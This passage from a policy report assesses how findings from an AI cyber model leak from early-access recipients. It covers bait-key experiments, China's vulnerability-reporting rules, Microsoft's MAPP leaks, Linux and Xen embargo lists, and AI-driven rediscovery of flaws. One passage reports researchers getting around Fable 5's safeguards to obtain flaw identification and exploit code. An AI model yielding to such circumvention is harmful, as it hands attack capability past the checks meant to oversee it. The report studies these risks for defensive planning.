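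Some data also spread without a break-in. Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Between July and October, computers belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two thirds. The same happened with requests sent through some US hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. Moore's explanation, quoted by Cybernews, is that a privacy flag binds only the first service to receive the request.

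### What the experiment means for early access

The stolen keys are an example of a shared cause. Around 200 keys, or roughly one for every 10,000 of the nearly two million prompts, went missing from one provider in the second half of October. If each prompt had leaked independently, the thefts would have been scattered over five months and many providers.

The experiment cannot be used to estimate a leak rate for an early-access programme. The published accounts report three compromised hosts but do not give the total, so the share that was compromised is unknown. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) notes that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose what their customers send. Much of the trouble occurred at resellers and lesser-known hosts, whereas Glasswing's members use Anthropic or a large cloud company. Moore recommends that anyone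 who cannot run a model on their own machines deal directly with a major provider.

The bait could also lead to errors in either direction. A thief can recognise a working key automatically and try it at once, but might overlook a finding written in ordinary prose, so the experiment may overstate how quickly someone would exploit a finding. It may also undercount thefts, because it detects one only when somebody uses the bait. The team would not have noticed a thief who copied a prompt and only read it.

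The results matter most for recipients whose employees also use other AI services. A programmer might paste a finding into a cheap coding assistant to get help with the patch, without realising that the request passes through two resellers. Verizon's data suggest this could easily happen. Among people who use AI services on company devices, 67 per cent use non-company accounts, and source code is the type of data they submit most often. If employees of 30 recipients use the same assistant, those recipients share a supplier that none of them has approved.

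The weekly key changes that Anthropic requires limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but some thieves in the experiment needed only hours. Phishing-resistant logins do more to prevent account theft.

A developer could use the same method in its own programme by giving each recipient a different fake key or web address alongside the real findings. If someone used one, the developer would know that a leak had occurred and which recipient's copy it came from, which investigators of government leaks often cannot establish. If the fakes given to 20 recipients were used in the same week, the developer would have reason to look for a supplier that all 20 shared.

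## How does the mix of countries change the risk?

A recipient's country can make leaks more likely even if the recipient has good security. The law there may require the recipient to report flaws to the government, officials may pressure its staff, and a developer abroad may have no practical way to punish it for a leak. China's 2021 reporting rules are the best-documented example of such a law. Microsoft has given security companies, including Chinese ones, early warnings of flaws since 2008, and has confirmed one leak by a Chinese partner and investigated others. But excluding foreign recipients also has a drawback, because people in many countries find and fix flaws in software that everyone uses.

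### What China's rules require

On 12 July 2021, three Chinese authorities, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued rules on security flaws in network products. The rules took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). According to The Stack, they apply to companies that make hardware or software or run networks "within the territory" of China, and to organisations and individuals that look for, collect or publish flaws.

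Most importantly, Article 7 requires vendors to pass flaw reports to MIIT within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Each report must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a patch exists and ban publishing proof-of-concept code. The ministry therefore often learns of a flaw before the public can.

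It is less clear whether a company must report flaws in other companies' products, the kind most recipients of an early warning would hold. Mok's summary ties the duties to a provider's own products. In the translation in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Article 6 only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report flaws. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study of China's flaw databases for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, say more broadly that companies doing business in China must report flaws in the products they make or use. Their evidence includes Chinese regulators' suspension of Alibaba Cloud from a partnership because it had not reported to them a flaw in Log4j, which is not an Alibaba product.

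A lawyer could argue from the text that a security firm in Beijing need not pass on a warning about someone else's software. The firm's managers might report it anyway because they remember what happened to Alibaba. A developer should plan for the broad reading, under which the firm must report the warning, because the firm bears the consequences of misreading the text.

Cary and Del Rosso found that MIIT must share the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, which gives partners access to them through its own database. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Another is a contractor to the Chinese military.

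USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states flatly that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The public evidence for this is mostly indirect. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and called the rules a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data. They also found that the emergency team's database published a few hundred industrial control system flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If researchers were still finding such flaws at the old rate, the ministry was apparently not passing them to the manufacturers, since a patch would have led to publication.

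### Pressure on companies and staff

The Chinese state could obtain findings even without the 2021 rules. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) says that a 2017 law requires all companies to support and cooperate with intelligence work. FDD is a Washington think tank that wants US companies to exclude Chinese ones from such programmes. The paper also says that many Chinese security firms have "cyber militia" units whose employees serve directly under the military. An engineer in such a unit might therefore answer to the military as well as to the company that signed the confidentiality agreement.

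Some Chinese companies also have an incentive to pass on flaws. The security ministry runs a second flaw database, and 151 companies had signed up to supply it by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership conditions that these companies must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. An employee who sees an unpatched flaw in a foreign partner's warning could help his employer meet its quota by passing it on. There is no public proof that anyone has done so, but many companies that have received such warnings also supply the database. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) found 19 Chinese companies in Microsoft's programme, and 12 of them were listed suppliers to the security ministry's database.

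A developer has few remedies after such a leak. It can expel the recipient or sue for breach of contract, but a Chinese court is unlikely to punish a company for giving its government a report that Chinese law required. Experts who spoke to The Wire China thought any lasting remedy would need action from the US government, but one, Adam Kozy of the consultancy SinaCyber, said he had not seen China fear US reprisals over this.

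Other governments also receive findings. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to take part in a US government clearing house for software flaws. Such reports are authorised, so they are not leaks, but a foreign software maker whose flaws were reported might see little difference. US companies report flaws voluntarily, as Cary and Del Rosso emphasise, so a US developer can still decide what to share.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

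The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), started in 2008, tells security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, so that their antivirus and intrusion-prevention products can block attacks from the first day. The programme had 81 participants in April 2021, according to TechCentral (2021), and more than 100 by March 2025, according to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025). Most got their warnings 24 hours ahead, and a smaller vetted group got them up to two weeks ahead. Microsoft publishes the list of members, so The Wire China could count the Chinese ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can make such a count for Project Glasswing, which has members in more than 15 countries.

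The first known leak came in 2012, when Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, exposed a major flaw in Windows. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* states that the company had broken its confidentiality agreement and was no longer a partner. Microsoft tightened its controls, starting with that year's May patches.

In 2021 a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium led attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers that affected tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking details of the flaws, according to a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. Press accounts did not name the companies, and Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak. It had already removed two other Chinese partners, Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, because of US export controls.

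### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The third case is the most serious and the hardest to judge. It involves SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In mid-May 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft then prepared a patch. The later dates come mainly from the timeline in Breached Company's *The SharePoint Hack That Changed Global Cybersecurity* and from FDD.

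| Date in 2025 | Event | Time before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Khoa demonstrates the flaw in Berlin | About 7½ weeks |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP partners | 14 days |
| 3 July | Second notice | 5 days |
| 7 July | Third notice, and first attacks seen | 1 day |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases the patch | |
| 18 July | One group begins using the flaws to spread ransomware | |
| 19 July | Microsoft admits the patch was incomplete | |
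| 21 July | Microsoft completes the repair | |

The attackers broke into more than 400 companies and government bodies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups and said two of them worked for the state.

The timing made many experts suspect a leak from MAPP. At least three groups had begun using the flaw one day before the patch, and experts told The Wire China that the date and the number of groups were highly unusual. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which ran the contest, said there had been a leak.

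The three notices came 14, five and one day before the patch, which matches the notice periods Microsoft gave different classes of partner. On that schedule, a company in the ordinary class would have heard of the flaw only on 7 July. Its warning could have caused that day's attacks only if someone passed it on and several groups built working attacks within hours. A leak from a partner with longer notice is more plausible, but the class the Chinese partners belonged to isn't publicly known.

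The attackers also had other ways to learn of the flaw. Anyone following the contest knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a skilled team had more than seven weeks to look for it. ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, and it saw screenshots that showed them recently fixing bugs in the version the attackers hit. No public evidence shows that these engineers were the source, but if they were, no MAPP partner was at fault.

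The dates make a MAPP leak a reasonable suspicion but do not prove it. If attackers who had found the flaw on their own were equally likely to start on any day between the contest and the patch, they would have had roughly a 26 per cent chance of starting in the last two weeks. If attackers relying on a leaked notice were certain to start then, someone who had thought a leak as likely as not before seeing the dates should raise the probability to 79 per cent. But Microsoft releases patches on a known monthly schedule, and attackers who expect a patch to close a flaw have good reason to use it just before the release. If half of those who had found the flaw on their own would start in the last two weeks, the probability rises only to 67 per cent.

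Microsoft investigated and does not appear to have published a result. In August 2025 its spokesperson David Cuddy would not discuss the findings and told Bloomberg there were "multiple working theories on the cause". FDD treats Microsoft's later restrictions on Chinese partners as apparent confirmation that those partners leaked. But a cautious company might impose the same restrictions on suspicion alone, and Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, thought Microsoft was probably under pressure to act.

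Even if a leak made the first attacks possible, it may not have caused most of the damage. After 8 July anyone could study the published patch for flaws it didn't fix, so ransomware gangs and others might have broken into many of the same servers without inside information.

### How often have MAPP partners leaked?

MAPP's record gives another rough estimate of the leak rate. The programme had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones in its first 17 years. If it averaged 80 partners over that time, or 1,360 partner-years, the rate would be between 0.07 and 0.2 per cent per partner per year.

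These figures look low because most partners had almost nothing to leak for most of the month. A company that learns of flaws 24 hours before each monthly release holds unpublished findings for only 12 days a year. At that level of notice, the 1,360 partner-years include only about 45 years of holding secrets, and the rate rises to between 2 and 7 per cent a year. If the average notice was five days instead, the rate would be between 0.4 and 1.3 per cent. The 1 per cent used as an illustration earlier falls within this wide range. Any unnoticed leaks would make the true rate higher.

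All three cases involved Chinese partners, who made up about a fifth of the members in 2025. If that share had always been a fifth and every partner had been equally likely to leak, the chance of all three cases involving Chinese partners would be less than 1 per cent. However, the two suspected cases are weak evidence because investigators looked at Chinese partners after finding that the attackers were Chinese. The attackers' nationality may therefore explain the pattern as well as the partners' behaviour does. The confirmed case proves little by itself, since a fifth of leaks would come from Chinese partners even if they were no more likely to leak than others. The law is a stronger reason to expect a higher rate of leaks in China, but it did not exist in 2012.

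Much of the public analysis also comes from one person. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, co-wrote *Sleight of hand* and is a leading expert source in both the Bloomberg and The Wire China articles, so agreement among these three sources is not independent confirmation.

### Less detail and shorter notice

In July 2025 Microsoft changed what it gives partners in countries with mandatory disclosure laws. It stopped sending them proof-of-concept code and said they would get a general written description when the patch came out. Its current rules are slightly more generous and give them that description six hours earlier. Microsoft now has the following tiers:

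| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Open to partners under a mandatory disclosure law? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, without proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | No |
| Validate | Not stated; by invitation, for partners who help test Microsoft's guidance | No |

Applicants must also declare any duty to report flaws to third parties, and must not sell tools for attacking networks.

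China's rules allow two days to report a flaw, so a partner in Beijing that gets six hours' notice can wait until the patch is public and still report on time. Partners that got 24 hours' notice under the old arrangement could do the same. Only those with longer notice had to choose between breaking the rules and reporting an unpatched flaw. A Chinese company that heard of the SharePoint flaw on 24 June and considered itself bound by the rules would have had to report it by 26 June, 12 days before the patch.

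The shorter notice doesn't stop a partner who wants to leak, since he can forward a message in a minute. Withholding the code helps more, because an attacker who gets only a general description has more work to do and only a six-hour head start. But partners in these countries also have less time and information to protect their customers.

An AI developer can copy this scheme only in part. It suits companies that build filters against attacks, because they can respond usefully within hours. A company that has to repair its own product may need weeks. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a router made in Hangzhou, only the manufacturer can properly fix it, and once told, the manufacturer has two days to report the flaw to the ministry. Under a 90-day embargo, the Chinese government could therefore know about the flaw for 88 days. The developer can send a shorter report without proof-of-concept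 code, but if the manufacturer obeys the law, the developer cannot get the router fixed without the ministry learning of the flaw.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

The US government has used a much blunter rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order letter gave no details of the security concern.

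Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the US order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not to a leak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found the method and used it to get the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code for exploiting one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its competitors', could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Whether or not that is right, a restriction based on nationality was a poor match for the problem, because the method would have worked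 just as well for an American.

The order took almost three weeks to undo. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of attempts to get around safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

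When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the international ones. These partners therefore waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5.

### Passports and workplaces

Rules based on nationality cover different people from rules based on location. In the following invented examples, the June order applies according to a person's nationality, while China's rules apply according to where a company operates.

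| Person | Under the US order of June 2026 | Employer's work there falls under China's 2021 rules? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a hospital-software company in Ohio | Keeps access | No |
| Indian citizen at a water company in Texas | Loses access | No |
| US citizen at a software company's Shanghai office | Keeps access | Yes |
| Chinese citizen at a router manufacturer in Hangzhou | Loses access | Yes |

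The order gets the two middle cases backwards if the aim is to avoid mandatory disclosure. The engineer in Texas has no duty to report anything to Beijing, while the American in Shanghai works for a company that may have one. A nationality rule makes more sense as protection against pressure on individuals, such as a foreign intelligence service threatening an engineer's parents back home. But it is still a crude safeguard, because most foreign nationals come from countries whose governments are unlikely to do this, and a spy can also recruit a citizen.

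The country of a company's headquarters is not a reliable guide either. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner and earns a little under 2 per cent of its revenue in China. Cary and Del Rosso interpret China's rules as requiring companies that do business there to report flaws in their products within two days. They also found a handful of foreign companies supplying the Chinese ministry with flaws in their own industrial products. It's unclear how far this duty extends to flaws that a company's American engineers find in the United States. Engineers outside the United States may also repair an American product, as Microsoft's China-based SharePoint team does.

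Microsoft's requirement that MAPP applicants declare reporting duties addresses the actual risk more directly. A developer could also ask for a list of the offices where employees will read findings. It could then let an American company join on condition that staff in its Shanghai office see nothing before the patch is released. Checking passports is also easier in a small programme than it was for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of users. An organisation with 25 approved account holders could check them all in a day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

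### Why admit foreign recipients?

Attackers in one country can exploit a flaw that only a company in another can fix. For example, Poland's emergency team helped to find six flaws in routers made by MikroTik, a Latvian company whose routers are used around the world. Under a programme with only American recipients, those repairs would have depended on chance or on someone outside the programme passing on the findings.

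Foreigners also find many of the flaws. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) argues that security everywhere benefits enormously from an international community of researchers. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, it found that Chinese researchers were a significant source of flaw reports worldwide, and that certain foreign companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist. In the SharePoint case, the researcher who showed Microsoft the flaw in Berlin worked for a Vietnamese company, and without him Microsoft might have learned of it only from the attacks.

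Some people defend even the Chinese memberships in MAPP. Microsoft has customers in China, many of whom use Chinese antivirus products. Cary called the 2025 restrictions a "fantastic change", but he acknowledges that Microsoft has to weigh the danger of attacks against the need to protect these customers. Kozy thinks Chinese partners are valuable because they give the United States a better view of what China can do, but he complains that Microsoft has done little to check which partners behave responsibly.

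These arguments support giving foreign organisations what they need for a particular job rather than giving every member everything. A foreign router manufacturer needs findings about its own routers, but not about American hospital software. The case for admission is weakest for a company, such as a security vendor in an early-warning programme, that repairs little and would receive details of many other companies' products.

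### A second recipient from the same country

A mandatory disclosure law can cause every recipient it covers to leak at once, so a second recipient under the same law may add much less risk than the first. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10 per cent chance that a state uses its laws or influence to collect a finding from every recipient in the country, and that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in some other way. The programme already has one recipient in this country and wants to give the same finding to a second.

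| Recipients holding the finding | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| One, in a country with such a law | 10.9% |
| Two, both in that country | 11.8% |
| Two, the second in a country without such a law | 11.8% |
| Two, the second in another country with its own such law | 20.6% |

If a country's law lets the state obtain findings from recipients, a second recipient there adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk of a leak, about a twelfth as much as the first. That is no more than a recipient in a country without such a law adds, because the state would already have the finding. A recipient in a different country with a similar law adds 9.7 points and creates a chance that two governments obtain the finding.

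This holds only if both recipients have the same finding. If two router manufacturers each receive findings about their own products, the second adds as much risk as the first.

It also assumes that the state treats all the companies in the country alike, when pressure may work better on some than on others. As a rough guide, 12 of the 19 Chinese partners in MAPP supplied flaws to the security ministry's database. If Microsoft had picked partners at random from the 19, the chance of including at least one supplier would have been 63 per cent with one partner, 88 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three. If the suppliers are the likely leakers, the second partner adds 25 percentage points to the chance of including one, about 40 per cent as much as the first, and the third adds only nine. These are the chances of admitting a company with a motive to leak, since being a supplier does not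 make a company a leaker.

In either version, if a developer has 19 recipients in one country, removing one hardly reduces the chance that the government there learns of a finding they all share. In 2012, Microsoft dealt with DPTech's breach of contract by expelling that one company, but to reduce the risk from the 2021 law, it had to change the terms for every partner in the country.

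## What have software embargo lists learned about small and large groups?

The people who run software embargo lists rely more on short embargoes than on small groups. Three well-documented cases, the Xen Project's list, the linux-distros list and the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, do not show that small groups keep secrets longer. When an embargo ended early and the reason is known, outsiders had found or guessed the flaw. Keeping the group small puts the organisations left out at a clear disadvantage, because they get the patch no sooner than attackers get the details.

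### Xen lets small companies in

Xen is a hypervisor, software that lets many customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. Its developers send patches for unpublished flaws to a pre-disclosure list, so members can prepare before the flaws become public.

At first the list admitted hosting companies only if they were large, and vendors only if their products were widely deployed. A small cloud company could not start patching until attackers could also read the advisory, and by then its larger competitors might have finished. Developers argued about this in a public thread in November 2012, *Make all public hosting providers eligible for the pre-disclosure list*. Ian Jackson considered what would follow from admitting any cloud provider, however small. Another participant replied that it might then make sense to admit a boutique software company with few customers.

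Lars Kurth, who chaired the Xen Project's advisory board, said the traditional wisdom was to keep embargo lists as small as possible, according to eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure*. The project's senior developers still unanimously approved widening their list, and the project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013) invited providers, vendors and distributors to apply "regardless of your size".

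Under Xen Project's *Security policy*, a free software project with two or three developers who each work a few hours a week is very likely to be accepted onto the embargo list. An organisation that runs Xen only for itself needs about 300,000 virtual machines to qualify, so a hospital group with 5,000 would not, although a hosting company with far fewer could. One possible reason is that a hosting company rents space on the same computer to strangers, who could use a flaw to attack one another.

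The open policy had a hard test in September 2014, during the embargo on a flaw called XSA-108. The project admitted 24 organisations to its list between 26 and 30 September, among them Alibaba and the games company Zynga. Some providers had also told their customers that they would be rebooting machines. The post-mortem, *Security policy ambiguities*, explains that these providers had read the policy as allowing such announcements, and that the security team did not object when others asked to do the same. Such an announcement reveals to attackers that a flaw exists, though not what it is, and may prompt other companies to apply to join the list.

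The project then asked its community how to handle applications that arrive during an embargo and what members may tell customers. Members may now reveal only that an issue exists, its number and the planned date. They may also run the patched version during the embargo if the security team agrees, which it normally does. Running it early protects members' customers up to two weeks before anyone else's.

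A large membership can also pressure the person who found the flaw. The project changed its rules on embargo control in January 2026. Under the current policy, once the security team has told the list about a flaw, the team controls any late change to the publication date, so that members cannot lobby the finder for more or less time.

The published list has 75 entries, including the project's own security team. If the other 74 hold a finding for the usual two working weeks, the exposure is 2.8 recipient-years per flaw. The policy's change history records several removals, including Google and Intel, and doesn't list a leak as the reason for any of them, though a leak could have gone unrecorded. Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360 are members, and two weeks' notice is much longer than the two days that China's rules allow for reporting a flaw to the ministry.

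### A shorter list with shorter secrets

The linux-distros list serves the makers of Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* listed 21 members in May 2025, including Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft. A companion list includes those 21 members and four makers of other operating systems.

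Openwall's list is harder to join than Xen's. A distribution needs at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, and someone established in the community must vouch for its representative. It must also help with the list's work, such as testing patches or watching for early disclosure. Xen asks each organisation for one shared address, so that staff changes do not cut the organisation off. Openwall subscribes named individuals with their own encryption keys, which makes it easier to know who received a message.

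No embargo on the list may last more than 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to produce a fix or, rarely, to protect essential systems. A member that leaks anything must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how far the information spread, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

For flaws in the kernel, the rules also keep the larger group out of the early work. A reporter must contact the kernel security team and wait for a fix before telling the distributions. For embargoed hardware flaws, the Linux kernel documentation names just three officers, who use an encrypted list. Bringing people in at different times can greatly reduce exposure. If three recipients work on a fix for 30 days and 21 others then join them for the last five, the total exposure is 210 recipient-days, a quarter of the 840 if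 all 24 knew for the full 35 days.

Openwall counted 139 embargoed reports on its lists from January to October 2026, with an average embargo of 8.62 days. With 21 members, that is about 0.5 recipient-years (members multiplied by embargo time) per flaw, or 69 in total if each flaw is counted separately. The total is somewhat too high because a few reports stayed on the list long after their planned dates. The longest entry, at almost 58 days, ended in a public post that labelled the report "AI slop".

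The planned and actual dates show that at least five embargoes ended early, four of them within about a day of reaching the list. One, on a kernel flaw, lasted less than three and a half hours. In another case, the issue was already public. The statistics don't give a cause for every early ending, so they don't rule out a leak by a member.

The best-known case is Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that could let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel maintainers at the end of April and sent patches to a networking developers' mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros with a planned five-day embargo. An "unrelated third party" published one of the flaws and an exploit for it the same day, and Kim released everything about four hours after his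 message to the list, while at least one flaw was still unpatched.

The secret got out in less than a day, but the 21 distributions may not have leaked it. The patches had been on a developers' mailing list for about a week, so a skilled reader could have worked out the flaw from them. If someone did, cutting the embargo list to five members would have made no difference.

### Spectre and Meltdown

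Spectre and Meltdown were processor flaws that could expose private data in a computer's memory. Google's Project Zero, the research team that found them, normally gives manufacturers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It allowed far longer this time because the flaws and their fixes were complex, according to companies' answers to Congress reported by SecurityWeek. The flaws stayed secret from June 2017 to early January 2018.

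The full number of companies that knew is not public. Congress questioned seven: Amazon, AMD, Apple, ARM, Google, Intel and Microsoft. If they all knew for about seven months, their combined exposure was 4.1 recipient-years. Every ten additional companies that knew for the whole period would add almost six recipient-years.

Intel reportedly told some customers, including Chinese companies, about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws before it told the US government (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Senator John Thune named Huawei as one of the Chinese manufacturers that heard before the public. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC both learned of the flaws from the public announcement.

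The flaws became public about a week before the planned date of 9 January. Google announced them early because press reports and speculation were already circulating, partly prompted by public Linux patches. As with Dirty Frag, repairing open-source software in public gave outsiders a clue, however discreet the companies had been. The embargo still lasted about 97 per cent of its planned length.

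Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that a House committee asked why the companies had left healthcare, manufacturing and energy out of the embargo. A hospital could not have repaired a processor, but with some notice it could have planned for urgent updates. The chip and software makers had months to prepare, while everyone else had to start in the first week of January. According to CyberScoop, Thune told reporters it had been "a big mistake" to warn some parties late and others not at all.

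### What the three cases can show

The table applies the illustrative rate of one leak per 100 recipient-years to each case.

| Group | Recipients | Length of secret | Exposure per secret, in recipient-years | Risk of a leak per secret | Known early endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xen | 74 | Usually two weeks | 2.8 | 2.8% | None recorded in the policy's change history |
| linux-distros | 21 | 8.6 days on average | 0.5 | 0.5% | At least 5 of 139 in 2026 |
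| Spectre and Meltdown | At least 7 | About seven months | At least 4.1 | At least 4% | Ended a week early |

On these figures, more embargoes have ended early on the smaller list than on the larger one. This is weak evidence of how discreet the members are, because Openwall publishes the dates of every embargo, while Xen's policy page lists only changes to its rules and membership.

The cases also cannot show how long each group could have kept a secret. Openwall ends embargoes after two weeks, even if its members could have stayed quiet for longer. The Spectre companies kept their secret for much longer, but the flaws affected processors all over the world, which put the companies under more pressure to stay quiet and gave reporters and researchers more reason to investigate. Three cases are too few to separate these effects from the effect of group size.

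The linux-distros figures allow a rough check on the leak rate. If members caused none of the five early endings, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4 leaks per 100 recipient-years. If they caused all five, the best estimate is about 7. Neither figure includes members' leaks to people who kept quiet. The illustrative rate of 1 per 100 is therefore possible, but so are rates several times higher or lower.

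### Adding more parties

Coordinators often can't choose a small group, because too many companies make the affected product. In *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification*, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) reviewed large-scale disclosures from the previous decade, which they define as those with five or more vendors. They warn that these can become very complicated and stressful. The finders of KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, began with at least six vendors in mind, and the group grew to 84. For Trojan Source, a way to hide malicious code from human reviewers, the number of vendors rose from 13 to 19.

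CERT/CC's guidance on secrecy favours short embargoes and telling few people early. But after Spectre, its analyst Art Manion said the response had been "reasonably successful" and could have included more vendors and the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. He explained that modern products share suppliers and components, so one flaw can affect many companies. Leaving some of them out limits the number of people who could leak, but it also leaves the flaw unfixed in their products.

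FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has a guide to disclosures that involve many parties. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos explain that it uses scenarios to show the difficulties that finders, vendors, defenders and users face. CERT/CC and others built VINCE, a shared platform for running such disclosures, to prevent many of the mistakes that the guide identifies. A platform can prevent accidents such as sending details to the wrong address, but 84 companies using it would still be less discreet than six.

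### When AI tools find the same flaw twice

The number of reports to linux-distros roughly doubled in a year. Openwall recorded 44 in the first seven months of 2025, or about six a month, compared with about 14 a month in 2026. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May that duplicate AI-assisted reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*.

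In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a large language model (LLM) had found. He also worried that maintainers who use LLMs to write patches may reveal embargoed details, because some services train on what users type. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but he wrote the next day that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

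Others had evidence that flaws were being rediscovered. Clemens Lang reported that several independent groups using LLMs were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. In the same discussion, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026), said he was seeing duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. This evidence covers only flaws that people reported to maintainers, so it does not show how often attackers find the same ones. But attackers can use similar tools and have no reason to report what they find.

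The length of an embargo matters more than the size of the group because outsiders can find the same flaw independently. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it on any given day. They would find it during 23 per cent of five-day embargoes, 51 per cent of 14-day embargoes and 99 per cent of 90-day ones. If 21 members each leaked once in 100 years on average, they would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the 14-day figure. Cutting the embargo from 14 days to five would therefore more than halve the risk, while halving the membership would barely change it.

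On linux-distros, embargoes on kernel flaws have shortened much more than embargoes overall. The 14-day limit stayed the same, and the median embargo fell from 7.0 days in early 2025 to 6.7 in 2026. The embargoes on the three kernel flaws reported in February and March lasted 14, 20 and 50 days. All ten on kernel flaws reported from June onwards ended within about a week, and half of them lasted almost exactly five days. The change followed Dirty Frag, but it is unclear from the records whether that case caused it.

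Some maintainers have stopped giving advance notice. Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes, wrote that he increasingly releases security fixes straight away, with unneeded details removed from their descriptions. This keeps the group that knows about a flaw as small as possible. But Yves-Alexis Perez replied that it also hides important fixes from the people who distribute software to users, and that without a warning "we definitely miss things here and there".

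Greg KH answered that a European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would eventually require all projects to report their security fixes, so others could follow those reports. The law seems unlikely to solve the problem. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) explains that mandatory reports cover only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so quiet fixes like Tarreau's are not covered. For exploited flaws, the law itself creates a large group of early recipients. From September 2026, a manufacturer must report such a flaw to its national emergency team and ENISA within 24 hours. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, which for software sold online could mean every EU country.

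## Does it matter whether recipients hold a copy or only an account?

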